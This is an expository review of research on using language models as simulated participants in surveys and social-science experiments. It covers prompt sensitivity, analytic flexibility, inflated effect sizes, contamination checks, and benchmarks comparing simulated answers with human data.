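The measure also favours models that always give the same answer. If a model split its answers evenly between two options, two sets of 25 answers to an *identical* prompt would have exactly the same counts only about 11% of the time, so the model would fail the test on most questions without any change to the prompt. A silicon sample with a human spread of opinion would therefore do badly. The small Llama models varied a great deal from one run to the next, while Mistral-7B almost always repeated its answers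 on ten-point scales, so its high score is little evidence of its value as a simulated participant.

Some changes had little effect. Models mostly kept their answers when Kamal and colleagues reworded the instructions, which is the nearest thing here to a small edit of a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question). Similarly, Huang, Diggans and colleagues found that the choice of model changed stated percentages more than the wording did. Brucks and Toubia added a sentence saying either that they had randomised the order and labels or that they had chosen them. GPT-4's preference for the first option stayed between 64% and 65%. But either sentence made Llama 3.1 switch from preferring the first option to preferring the second, so an edit that has little effect in one model still needs checking in others.

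### The researcher's choices

A researcher must also choose the model, the temperature, the amount of detail in the persona and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Psychologists call the freedom to choose among many defensible methods *analytic flexibility*. In research with people, it can turn chance patterns into published findings, because researchers may try several analyses and report the one that worked. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh argue that the problem now starts earlier, with prompts whose details researchers don't disclose.

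*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how far the choice of model, settings and prompt can move a conclusion. The first of its two studies used 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. It simulated all 85 people with each of 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning, three amounts of personal detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

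The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real participants, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the configuration. A researcher could have reported a strong positive link, a negative one or none, and defended the method in each case. Changing the temperature alone could change the sign of the correlation. With GPT-3.5, full personal details and one question per prompt, it was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

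A weakness of this comparison is that the human correlation is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 85 people. Cummins tests this by splitting the human sample into random halves, whose correlations typically differed by 0.24. The silicon samples' correlations differed from that of a human half by only slightly more, 0.26, so by that standard they did rather well. But sampling error among people can't explain why the configurations disagree with one another, since they all simulated the same participants. Random variation in the models' output doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, because the configurations at temperature 0 covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78.

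The second study used more people and tested a better-known result. Argyle and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 could reproduce the associations between political and personal characteristics in the 2016 American election survey. For each pair of characteristics, they computed Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, for both the human data and the simulated answers. Across all pairs, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins repeated the procedure with 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations. Thirteen of these produced too few usable answers, in part because models refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. The other 53 gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.84, with a median of 0.58, so the original result was within the range but above the median.

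No configuration was best in general. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5, with a narrative persona and full information, did best in the second study. The same model, temperature and level of information ranked near the bottom quarter when Cummins used them to recover the correlation in the first study. Even within the first study, configurations that ranked individuals more accurately tended to be slightly worse at recovering the link between the questionnaires. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar reversal. A model trained on the writing of particular groups matched their answers to single questions more closely than persona prompts did, but persona prompts were marginally better at reproducing which answers go together, and neither method got close to the human pattern.

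In Cummins's first study, the amount of personal detail was related to four of the five measures of accuracy, while the way the questions were presented was related to only one. More detail generally improved the ranking of people. But another test compared how well the configurations and one half of the human sample predicted the correlation in the other half. The configurations that most often beat the human half used little or no personal information, even though the method is supposed to work by describing people. Other evidence on personas is also mixed. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, cite one recent study in which persona prompts brought three models closer to people and another in which they had limited and partly harmful effects.

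The way questions are presented can affect how accurately a model reproduces groups while hardly affecting its accuracy for individuals. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) simulated 7,530 Americans who had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama-3.3-70B, asking all 16 questions in one prompt brought the distributions for subgroups about 8% closer to the human ones than asking each question separately. The average error for individuals hardly changed, at 17.7 points compared with 17.9. The single prompt also took less than half the computing time. Some of the smaller models did better when the questions were asked in sequence or separately.

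Cummins recommends choosing a configuration on half of the human data and testing it on the other half. In the first study, the chosen configuration's correlation differed from the human one by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.38 in the other half. Each half had about 40 people, and the close match was mostly luck. The procedure worked reasonably well in the second study, where the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

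### Comparing two messages

Companies use simulated participants to test which of two messages customers prefer. Because a model's answer may depend on the exact wording, a careful researcher will try several paraphrases of each message. Helm and Priebe (2026) show in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that doing this invalidates the usual statistical tests.

In their example, each persona reads a message saying that a customer wants to buy either sneakers or boots, and says whether it would be interested too. The sign test, a standard choice for such data, counts the personas that said "yes" more often to one message than to the other. If neither message is better, each persona should be equally likely to favour either one. If the N personas are also independent, this count, S, has a variance of N/4.

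They are not independent, because all of them read the same paraphrases. If one paraphrase happens to sound more attractive to the model, it raises the answers of many personas at once. Writing c for the covariance between two personas' results (how much they move together), the true variance is

Var(S) = N/4 + N(N − 1)c.

With 50 personas and a correlation of just 0.2 between their results, c is 0.05. The variance is then 135 instead of 12.5, and the standard deviation is nearly 12 instead of 3.5. In a sign test, the preference counts as significant when at least 33 or at most 17 of the 50 personas favour a given message. With a standard deviation of 12, that would happen by chance about half the time. Adding personas makes such false positives more likely, because the second term of the variance grows with the square of N.

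Helm and Priebe confirmed this by splitting 50 paraphrases of the same message about sneakers into two groups, so that any "preference" between the groups had to be false. With 50 personas and ten paraphrases per group, the sign test found a preference in 53% to 59% of trials with the four Mistral models, when it should have found one in 5%. In the worst settings, standard tests found false preferences more than 80% of the time.

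Their replacement treats the paraphrase, not the persona, as the unit of evidence:

1. For each pair of paraphrases, one from each message, average the difference in "yes" answers over all personas.
2. Average these differences to get the overall effect.
3. Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, as if the two messages had swapped places, and compute the overall effect again. Repeat this many times.
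4. The p-value is the share of these shuffled effects that are at least as large, in either direction, as the real one.

In the same sneaker comparison, this permutation test gave false results in 5% to 8% of trials.

The number of paraphrases now limits what a study can detect. With the same number of calls to the model, 20 paraphrases asked five times each revealed Mistral-8B's preference between sneakers and boots in 67% of trials, against 16% for five paraphrases asked 20 times each. There is a simple reason to avoid very small numbers. Five differences have only 32 combinations of signs, and the real combination and its mirror image always count as equally large, so the p-value can't properly fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. (The paper nonetheless reports some significant results with five, so its program may not match the description exactly.)

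Even a valid test depends on good paraphrases, and the list for sneakers includes "running shoes", which not every shopper would accept as the same thing. The test also applies to only one model at a time. Mistral-8B preferred sneakers and Qwen3-8B preferred boots, so a company using only one of them could have reached a statistically sound conclusion that the other contradicted.

### Stability and accuracy

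Researchers can make a simulated survey much more repeatable without making it more accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from the blog of a German research centre, summarises a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested repeatability and accuracy separately. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, generating 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collecting three samples of real people. Together, the data contained 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

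The consistency of the synthetic samples between waves depended on how the researchers generated them. When they used a single prompt to generate a whole batch of respondents, the average pass rate for consistency was 0.59. Generating the respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples.

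Agreement with the human samples averaged below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and better generation methods improved it far less than they improved consistency. A company that judged the two-stage method only by repeating its survey would have found it as dependable as a human panel. Demographics and broad preferences were similar each week, but opinions of the product and the relationships between variables, which are often what market researchers want to know, were substantially less stable.

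## Published experiments repeated with models as participants

A published experiment gives researchers a known result to check a simulation against. They show a model the original materials, assign the simulated participants to the original conditions and run the original analysis on the answers. Early work did this for a handful of famous studies, and later work for dozens or hundreds. In most of this work, the models often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.

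### Four classic studies and a crowd that knew everything

Aher and colleagues repeated four studies with OpenAI models released up to early 2023, all long obsolete. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 with a second player, and neither gets anything if the second player rejects the offer. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people usually reject very unfair ones. The researchers tested every offer from $0 to $10 on 10,000 pairs of named players. The largest model almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. Smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer.

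The participants' names also affected the results. Simulated men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man 20% of the time. Human studies have reported gender differences in this game, but not consistently, so it is hard to tell whether the model reproduced human behaviour or a stereotype.

The same model tended to judge "garden path" sentences ungrammatical, as people do. These are grammatical sentences that readers misread at first, such as "The old man the boat". In the simulated version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. This gap of ten percentage points is within sampling error because the original experiment had so few participants.

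The fourth study, on the wisdom of crowds, failed to reproduce the spread of human guesses. The wisdom of crowds is the finding that the median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth although most of the guesses are not. In the classic 1907 case, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was off by 9 pounds, while the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions, five from an earlier human study and five of their own. With the three newest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, at least half of the simulated participants gave the exact answer, even to questions such as the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). On the five questions with human data, the middle half of the simulated answers had no spread.

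Aher and colleagues called this a *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They suspected that it came from training models to be more truthful, because the earlier models did not show it. That is a reasonable guess, but the newer models were also more capable, and the experiment could not separate the two causes. The distortion removes the effect being studied, since a crowd can only be wiser than its members if the members make mistakes.

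In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated psychology experiments on people. On some questions the model gave nearly the same answer in every run. Those answers can't be analysed in the usual way, because a statistical test compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and the answers within each group barely varied.

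### Predicting 469 effects

The strongest evidence for simulated experiments comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, publicly recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that the collection contains only results that came out well.

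For each experiment, the team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the message and survey question that real participants had seen, and asked how such people would respond. They averaged the simulated responses in each condition, took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect, and compared the predicted effects with the measured ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85.

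The model's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people the researchers asked to predict the same results. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the study, reports that combining the model's predictions with the human ones beat either source alone, so their errors must partly differ. Prominent open-weight models also did well.

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found similar results for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so this ability was new when GPT-4 appeared.

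Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. A megastudy tests many treatments against the same outcome, such as dozens of messages meant to encourage vaccination. Part of the drop may occur because effects differ a great deal across 70 unrelated experiments, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among treatments designed to do the same job. But many users want simulations to help them choose among similar messages, so the megastudies are probably the better guide to practical value.

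GPT-4 also overestimated the effects systematically, by a factor of about two according to Bickley.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so preference tuning does not prevent a model from accurately predicting which treatments move American opinion most. Only the same test on GPT-4's base model could show whether tuning helped or hurt those predictions.

### Effects that come out too large

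*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 as participants. The experiments were scenario-based, meaning that participants read about a situation and answered questions about it, which suits a language model. In the revised version of June 2025, the models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on something else, such as the participant's gender.

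Those rates are suspiciously high by human standards. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project that retested published findings on new human participants and confirmed about half. The two sets of studies differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if simulations confirm published findings more often than experiments with people do, they may be reproducing what researchers expected to find.

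The experiments without a human effect bear this out. Where the original study had reported no significant result, the models produced one in 68–83% of cases. Imagine 100 hypotheses of which half are true for people. At the middle of the two ranges, the models would confirm about 38 of the 50 true ones and report a significant effect for about 38 of the 50 others. Someone who ran only the simulation would be right about half of the time when it found an effect, which is no better than before running it. (Some of the published null results may be real effects that the original sample was too small to detect, in which case the models did somewhat better than this.)

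The simulated effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. Cui and colleagues measured them on Fisher's *z* scale, a transformation of the correlation *r* between treatment and outcome. For two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4)  and  z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

where d is the standardised effect. Too little variation among simulated participants, which inflates d, could produce the whole excess. If a treatment moves everyone's average by 0.5 points and the human standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.33 and z is 0.17. If the model's average moves by exactly the same 0.5 points but its standard deviation is 0.6, d is 0.83 and z is 0.41, or 2.4 times as large.

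The model's smaller standard deviation can also turn a null result into a significant one. With 100 participants per group, a difference of 0.2 points gives a t-statistic of 0.9 with the human standard deviation and 2.4 with the model's. Only the second passes the usual threshold for significance, which is about 2.

The data support this explanation only in part. Cui and colleagues report narrower confidence intervals for the models and suggest that the models' data are less noisy, which fits the explanation. But a narrow interval doesn't show whether the difference between the averages is the right size. In the *Nature* study, the predicted effect was the difference between simulated responses in two conditions. A narrow spread can double that figure only if the difference is divided by the spread. Otherwise, the averages must be too far apart. Probably the simulated responses vary too little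 and their averages also differ too much. Separating the two faults would require comparing the raw means and standard deviations of the human and simulated samples.

All simulated participants in a condition read the same text, so its wording may add to the false positives, as in the comparisons of paraphrased messages described earlier.

Cui and colleagues also found significantly lower replication rates for studies on race, gender and ethics. This may be because training teaches models to give the approved answer on such subjects, but comparing three finished models can't establish that cause.

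### Twelve studies, scored one hypothesis at a time

A replication rate counts each result as either replicated or not, although p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 reflect practically the same evidence. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that keeps the uncertainty in each result. They presented it in February in *HumanStudy-Bench* and revised it in May in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*.

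The team chose 12 classic studies from about 100 candidates. They cover the framing effect (people prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses), the false consensus effect (people overestimate how many others share their choices) and several strategic games. Software extracts the procedure and statistical tests from each article, people check the result, and simulated participants then go through the whole procedure. The May version scores 45 hypotheses, each supported by later human studies.

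The main score, the Probability Alignment Score, starts from a Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. With no prior reason to favour either possibility, the probability that the effect exists is

π = Λ / (1 + Λ).

The researchers calculate π for people (πₕ) and for the simulated participants (πₐ). The score is the probability that both have the effect or both lack it:

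PAS = πₕ πₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ).

In the false consensus study, the human evidence is so strong that πₕ is practically 1. If a model's answers give Λ = 0.15, πₐ and the score are both 0.13. The February paper gives a score of about 0.20, which doesn't follow from its own formula. The version in use also separates positive from negative effects, so a model with a strong effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero. When the human evidence is ambiguous, the simple formula gives about 0.5 whatever the model does, which keeps chance results in small human samples from counting heavily for or against the model.

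A second measure, the Effect Consistency Score, compares effect sizes. It resembles a correlation but also penalises effects on the wrong scale. Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the simulated effects are double those. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the Effect Consistency Score (in its simplest, unweighted form) is 0.36. The same predictions can therefore do very well in a study like the one in *Nature* and poorly on this measure.

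Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four ways of setting up the participant, each with 6,588 simulated participants. The averages in the table are over the ten models.

| Description of the participant | Agreement on conclusions (PAS), average | Lowest and highest model | Agreement on sizes (ECS), average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.10 |
| "You are a participant in a study" | 0.44 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.13 |
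| Demographic details | 0.48 | 0.42–0.54 | 0.15 |
| Backstory | 0.47 | 0.39–0.59 | 0.15 |

A score of 0.46 means that simulated and human participants are expected to support the same conclusion on slightly less than half of the tests. On individual tests, models tended either to match the human conclusion clearly or to miss it clearly. The February paper likewise describes the models' behaviour as having two peaks where people's has one. Low variation among simulated participants would help to explain this, because it makes the evidence from a silicon sample look decisive in either direction.

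Adding detail about the participant hardly changed the average score, but some scores rose a lot and others fell a lot. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory raised its score on individual judgement from 0.50 to 0.67 and lowered its score on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. A researcher who tuned the description on one kind of experiment could easily lower the score on another.

Larger models didn't reliably do better either, and combining several models didn't help. In the cleanest comparison, between two open models from OpenAI, the 20-billion-parameter version beat the 120-billion-parameter one under three of the four descriptions. But the ten models include several small, inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, and none of the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark shows that size alone doesn't solve the problem within that range, but the best current models might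 perform differently.

The low scores for effect size also need some caution, because the benchmark compares models with the effect published in the original study. Classic studies often reported larger effects than later ones found. The framing effect, for instance, was 1.05 in the original study but between 0.31 and 0.97 on similar scales in the follow-ups that Liu and colleagues list. A model that matched the follow-ups would lose points even if their results were more accurate.

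### Could the models simply remember the results?

Many of these experiments appear in textbooks, and the models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of them. A model could therefore reproduce a finding from memory, which would not help with a new experiment.

Aher and colleagues wrote 24 new garden path sentences, a new obedience scenario and new general-knowledge questions so that a model couldn't rely on recalling particular items. A model could still recognise the type of experiment and respond the way people are expected to.

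HumanStudy-Bench suggests that recall of published findings raises models' scores less than one might fear. Its studies are famous, so models that simply reproduced the known findings should have scored close to 1, but the models tested scored lower. Apparently a model can be trained on descriptions of a bias without showing that bias when it answers as a participant.

Results that did not exist when the model was trained make a better test. In the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, the correlation for studies still unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff was 0.90, slightly above the 0.85 for the whole archive. The published paper also reports high correlations for studies not yet published or posted by that date. If the model had relied on memory for the overall result, the correlation should have been lower for these studies.

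*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) applied the same test to recent models and a wider range of experiments, including field trials. Vivalt gave models each study's preregistration, without web access, and asked them to forecast effects first made public after the model's cutoff. The sample has 1,459 forecasts from 36 papers released in 2026. Because GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was the end of April, it could be judged on 862 forecasts from 21 papers.

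Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the effects were small, so a comparison with a simple rule is more informative. Always predicting the average effect of the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for that rule and 0.040 for always predicting zero. Newer models generally did better than GPT-5.1, the oldest tested, but differed little from each other.

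Vivalt checked in several ways whether the results had leaked to the models. She excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press, and asked the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, but recognised some that she had excluded. She also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, on the assumption that these would include any leaked results. The models' forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than forecasts based on the average of the other papers.

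These checks make literal recall an unlikely explanation. Knowledge of similar experiments surely helps the models, as it helps human experts, so forecasts should be worst where there is little earlier research. Vivalt's sample may also favour the models. She could match only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the preregistrations to a suitable published result, and studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

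The forecasts were also close to the right size. In the newest sample, the lines relating forecasts to results had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would be a perfect match in scale. Most of the models gave sensible margins of error. Their 80% ranges contained the reported effect between 75% and 83% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1.

Vivalt asked models to estimate the effect directly, as Lippert and colleagues had done, rather than to answer as participants. The studies and models differ too much from those of Cui and colleagues for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that much of the exaggeration arises when a model answers as one person after another. The same model may be able to estimate roughly how large such effects are when asked directly. Similarly, models often describe a group's opinions more accurately by estimating percentages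 than by answering as its members.

### Why the average is the easy part

An average effect is a difference between two means, and many errors cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the true human means with and without a treatment. A model's means contain an error b that is the same in both conditions and errors e₁ and e₀ that are not:

(μ₁ + b + e₁) − (μ₀ + b + e₀) = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (e₁ − e₀).

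The shared error b cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other. If people rate a carbon tax at 3.8 without an argument for it and 4.3 with one, and a model gives 5.0 and 5.5, the model's ratings are 1.2 points too high in both conditions, but its estimate of the argument's effect, 0.5 points, is exactly right. The same ratings would be badly misleading as a survey of opinion.

Very different sets of answers can also have the same average effect. A rise of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved up by one point or that a sixth of them moved up by three. In the second case most people ignored the argument, which a campaigner would want to know. A model that moved every simulated participant up by half a point would predict the average correctly but would not show that most people ignored the argument.

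An interaction is a difference between two differences, so fewer of a model's errors cancel out. To predict that an argument works better on women than on men, a model must estimate the effect correctly for each group, or at least make the same error in both. This may be why Cui and colleagues found a lower replication rate for interactions. Interactions are also harder to measure in people. With the same number of participants, the standard error of the difference between two groups' effects is twice that of the average effect, so some of the published interactions that the models missed may have been chance findings.

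Bickley notes that the model in the *Nature* study was broadly accurate across demographic groups but somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. An average over all participants would hide this difference.

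## Survey answers compared with those of populations and groups

Surveys are in one respect a harder test of simulated participants than experiments that need only an average effect. An experiment compares conditions, so errors that a model makes in both can cancel out. A survey has no second condition, so if a pollster wants to know what share of adults approve of the president, any bias in the model's answers biases the estimate.

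Companies nonetheless sell simulated surveys. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that one of them, Aaru, recently reached a $1 billion valuation, and that the news site Axios relied on Aaru's findings for a story saying that most people trust their own doctors and nurses.

### Close averages, narrow spreads

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared language models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not eliminate the difference. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of some groups poorly, including people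 over 65.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to adopt personas with demographic and political characteristics and rate their feelings towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. But the simulated ratings varied far less than the real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but a lack of variation has appeared repeatedly in later work.

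A narrow spread distorts results most at the ends of the scale. Suppose people rate a group at 50 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. About 16% of them then rate it below 25. In a silicon sample with the same average but a standard deviation of 8, about one simulated participant in a thousand does. Anyone using that sample to estimate how many people strongly dislike the group would conclude that almost nobody does, even though the sample's average is correct.

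Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) report that simulated inflation expectations have a mean close to the human one but a far narrower spread. Researchers can't use such a sample to estimate how many households expect very high inflation, or how much households disagree.

### Twenty datasets and 45 models

The broadest comparison is SIMBENCH, which scores a model by how much closer it comes to the human answers than a uniform guess does. Hu and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets with participants in more than 130 countries. Only 27.9% of the data come from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The questions ask people to describe themselves, state an opinion, choose between gambles or courses of action, judge a joke or a sentence, or answer a factual question. All are multiple-choice and in English, even those people originally answered in another language, so the benchmark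 can't show whether a model simulates Peruvians, for example, better in Spanish.

Each prompt describes a group rather than a single respondent, and the model is scored on the distribution of answers it gives for that group. In one part of the benchmark (7,167 questions), the group is everyone who answered, such as American workers on a crowdsourcing site. In the other part (6,343 questions), it is people who share one attribute, such as being aged 30 to 49. The overall score is the average of the two parts.

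Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.80 out of 100. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than giving every option the same share.

A score of 40.80 is easier to judge as a distance. On broad populations the uniform guess is 0.335 from the human answers on average, so a model with that score would be roughly 0.20 away. About one answer in five would have to move to another option. For comparison, take a question on which people split 50/30/20. A random sample of 1,000 people would typically miss the true split by about 0.02, and a random sample of eight people by about 0.20. (Real polls also have errors that don't come from sampling, so their practical advantage is smaller than this suggests.)

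Larger models scored higher. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of a model's size adds about the same number of points. In the tuned Qwen2.5 family, however, the gain per doubling shrank. The score rose from −12.0 at 3 billion parameters to 23.8 at 32 billion, or about ten points per doubling, and then to 27.6 at 72 billion, or about three per doubling. These are only three models, but their scores give little reason to think that increasing size alone would raise the family's scores much further.

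Longer reasoning made almost no difference to the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 with a prompt to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.3 points with the same kind of prompt, and o4-mini scored 1.2 points higher on its high reasoning setting than on its low one. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the simulated answers too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. The task may also depend on knowledge of how a population answers, which a model that lacks it can't work out by thinking longer.

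The second explanation fits another of their results. Across eight models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the mathematics figure is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

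All 45 models date from the first half of 2025 or before, several generations behind the current ones. If simulation accuracy rises with general knowledge, newer models should score higher, but some evidence suggests they may not. The survey company Verasight tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS and reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve its accuracy, and sometimes reduced it.

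### Opinions, choices and unpopular traits

Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions, attitudes and the respondents themselves, such as those from Pew and Afrobarometer, which surveys African countries. They did worse when people had to choose an action, whether between risky gambles or in a moral dilemma. Hu and colleagues read this as a gap between the values that models state and the actions they choose. A simpler explanation is that training data contains far more evidence about opinions than about choices, because newspapers and research institutes often publish opinion polls, while few people write about how many participants chose each gamble.

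Verasight's results for THESEUS support the simpler reading, at least within surveys. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 on the "generic ballot", which asks which party people would vote for in elections to Congress. American pollsters ask both questions constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS missed by as much as 12.8 points. All these questions are of roughly the same type, but they differ in how much polling has been published on them.

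The worst results in SIMBENCH came from questionnaires on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracies, and from ratings of jokes. Even the best models often did worse on these than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training models to avoid objectionable views, which would make it hard for them to portray people who hold those views. That is plausible for Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs, but it doesn't obviously explain the jokes. However, GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above its overall score, so a tuned model can sometimes describe views that its developer would not want it to express as its own.

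Some of the extreme scores may also come from the formula, because it divides by the uniform guess's error, which is small in datasets where people's answers are spread widely. An error of 0.15 gives a score of −50 in a dataset where the uniform guess is 0.10 away, and a score of +62.5 in one where it is 0.40 away. A low score on jokes, on which tastes differ, therefore means that the model's percentages were less useful than a uniform guess made without a model, but not necessarily that they were further off than in an opinion survey with a good score.

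### Describing a group

For the second half of the benchmark, Hu and colleagues compared a model's score for a particular group with its score for the whole population on the same question. All five leading models they examined scored lower for the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The size of the drop depended heavily on which attribute the prompt mentioned.

| Attribute in the prompt | Change in score |
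|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers picked questions on which demographic groups differ most, so they regard these losses as an upper bound. The order of the rows is harder to interpret. Men and women answer many survey questions similarly, and on those a model can ignore the word "women" in the prompt and lose nothing. People who attend services every week may differ much more from people who never do, which leaves a model more room for error. The small loss for gender is therefore weak evidence that models can reproduce how women's opinions differ from men's.

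Each prompt in SIMBENCH mentions one attribute, because groups that combine several are too small in most surveys to give reliable percentages. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy falls substantially for the less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. This undercuts one of the main hopes for the method, that it could stand in for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. The training data presumably contains the least text about these same people, and what the model learned about Black Americans and about Republicans separately suggests opposite answers. Kennedy and colleagues also found that changing the order in which the prompt listed facts about a respondent could move the overall result by ten points or more.

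### Correct totals from wrong groups

Errors in groups need not show up in the total. Let w be a group's share of the population and e the error in its simulated percentage, positive if the figure is too high. The error in the national figure is

E = Σ w · e, summed over all groups.

Because the errors keep their signs, an overestimate for one group can offset an underestimate for another. The table shows two invented silicon samples for a policy that 51% of the population supports. The population is 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents.

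| Support for the policy | People | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 97% | 64% |
| Independents | 55% | 50% | 53% |
| Republicans | 20% | 5% | 37% |
| **Nation** | **51%** | **51%** | **51%** |
| Average error for a group | – | 12 points | 12 points |
| Share of disagreement that lies between groups | 29% | 68% | 6% |

Both samples would pass a check against a national poll, even though the two parties agree on nothing in sample A and hardly differ in sample B.

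The last row follows from an identity. For a yes/no question with national support p and support pᵍ in group g,

p(1 − p) = Σ w · pᵍ(1 − pᵍ) + Σ w · (pᵍ − p)².

The left side measures total disagreement. On the right, the first sum is disagreement within groups, and the second is the difference between groups. If a model gets the national figure right, the left side is fixed, so a model that understates disagreement within groups must overstate the differences between them by the same amount, and vice versa.

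Group errors that cancel out in the national total no longer cancel out when the mix of groups changes. In a state with 30% Democrats, 15% independents and 55% Republicans, true support in the example would be 43%, but sample A would give 39% and sample B 47.5%. Checking either sample only against national polls would not reveal these errors.

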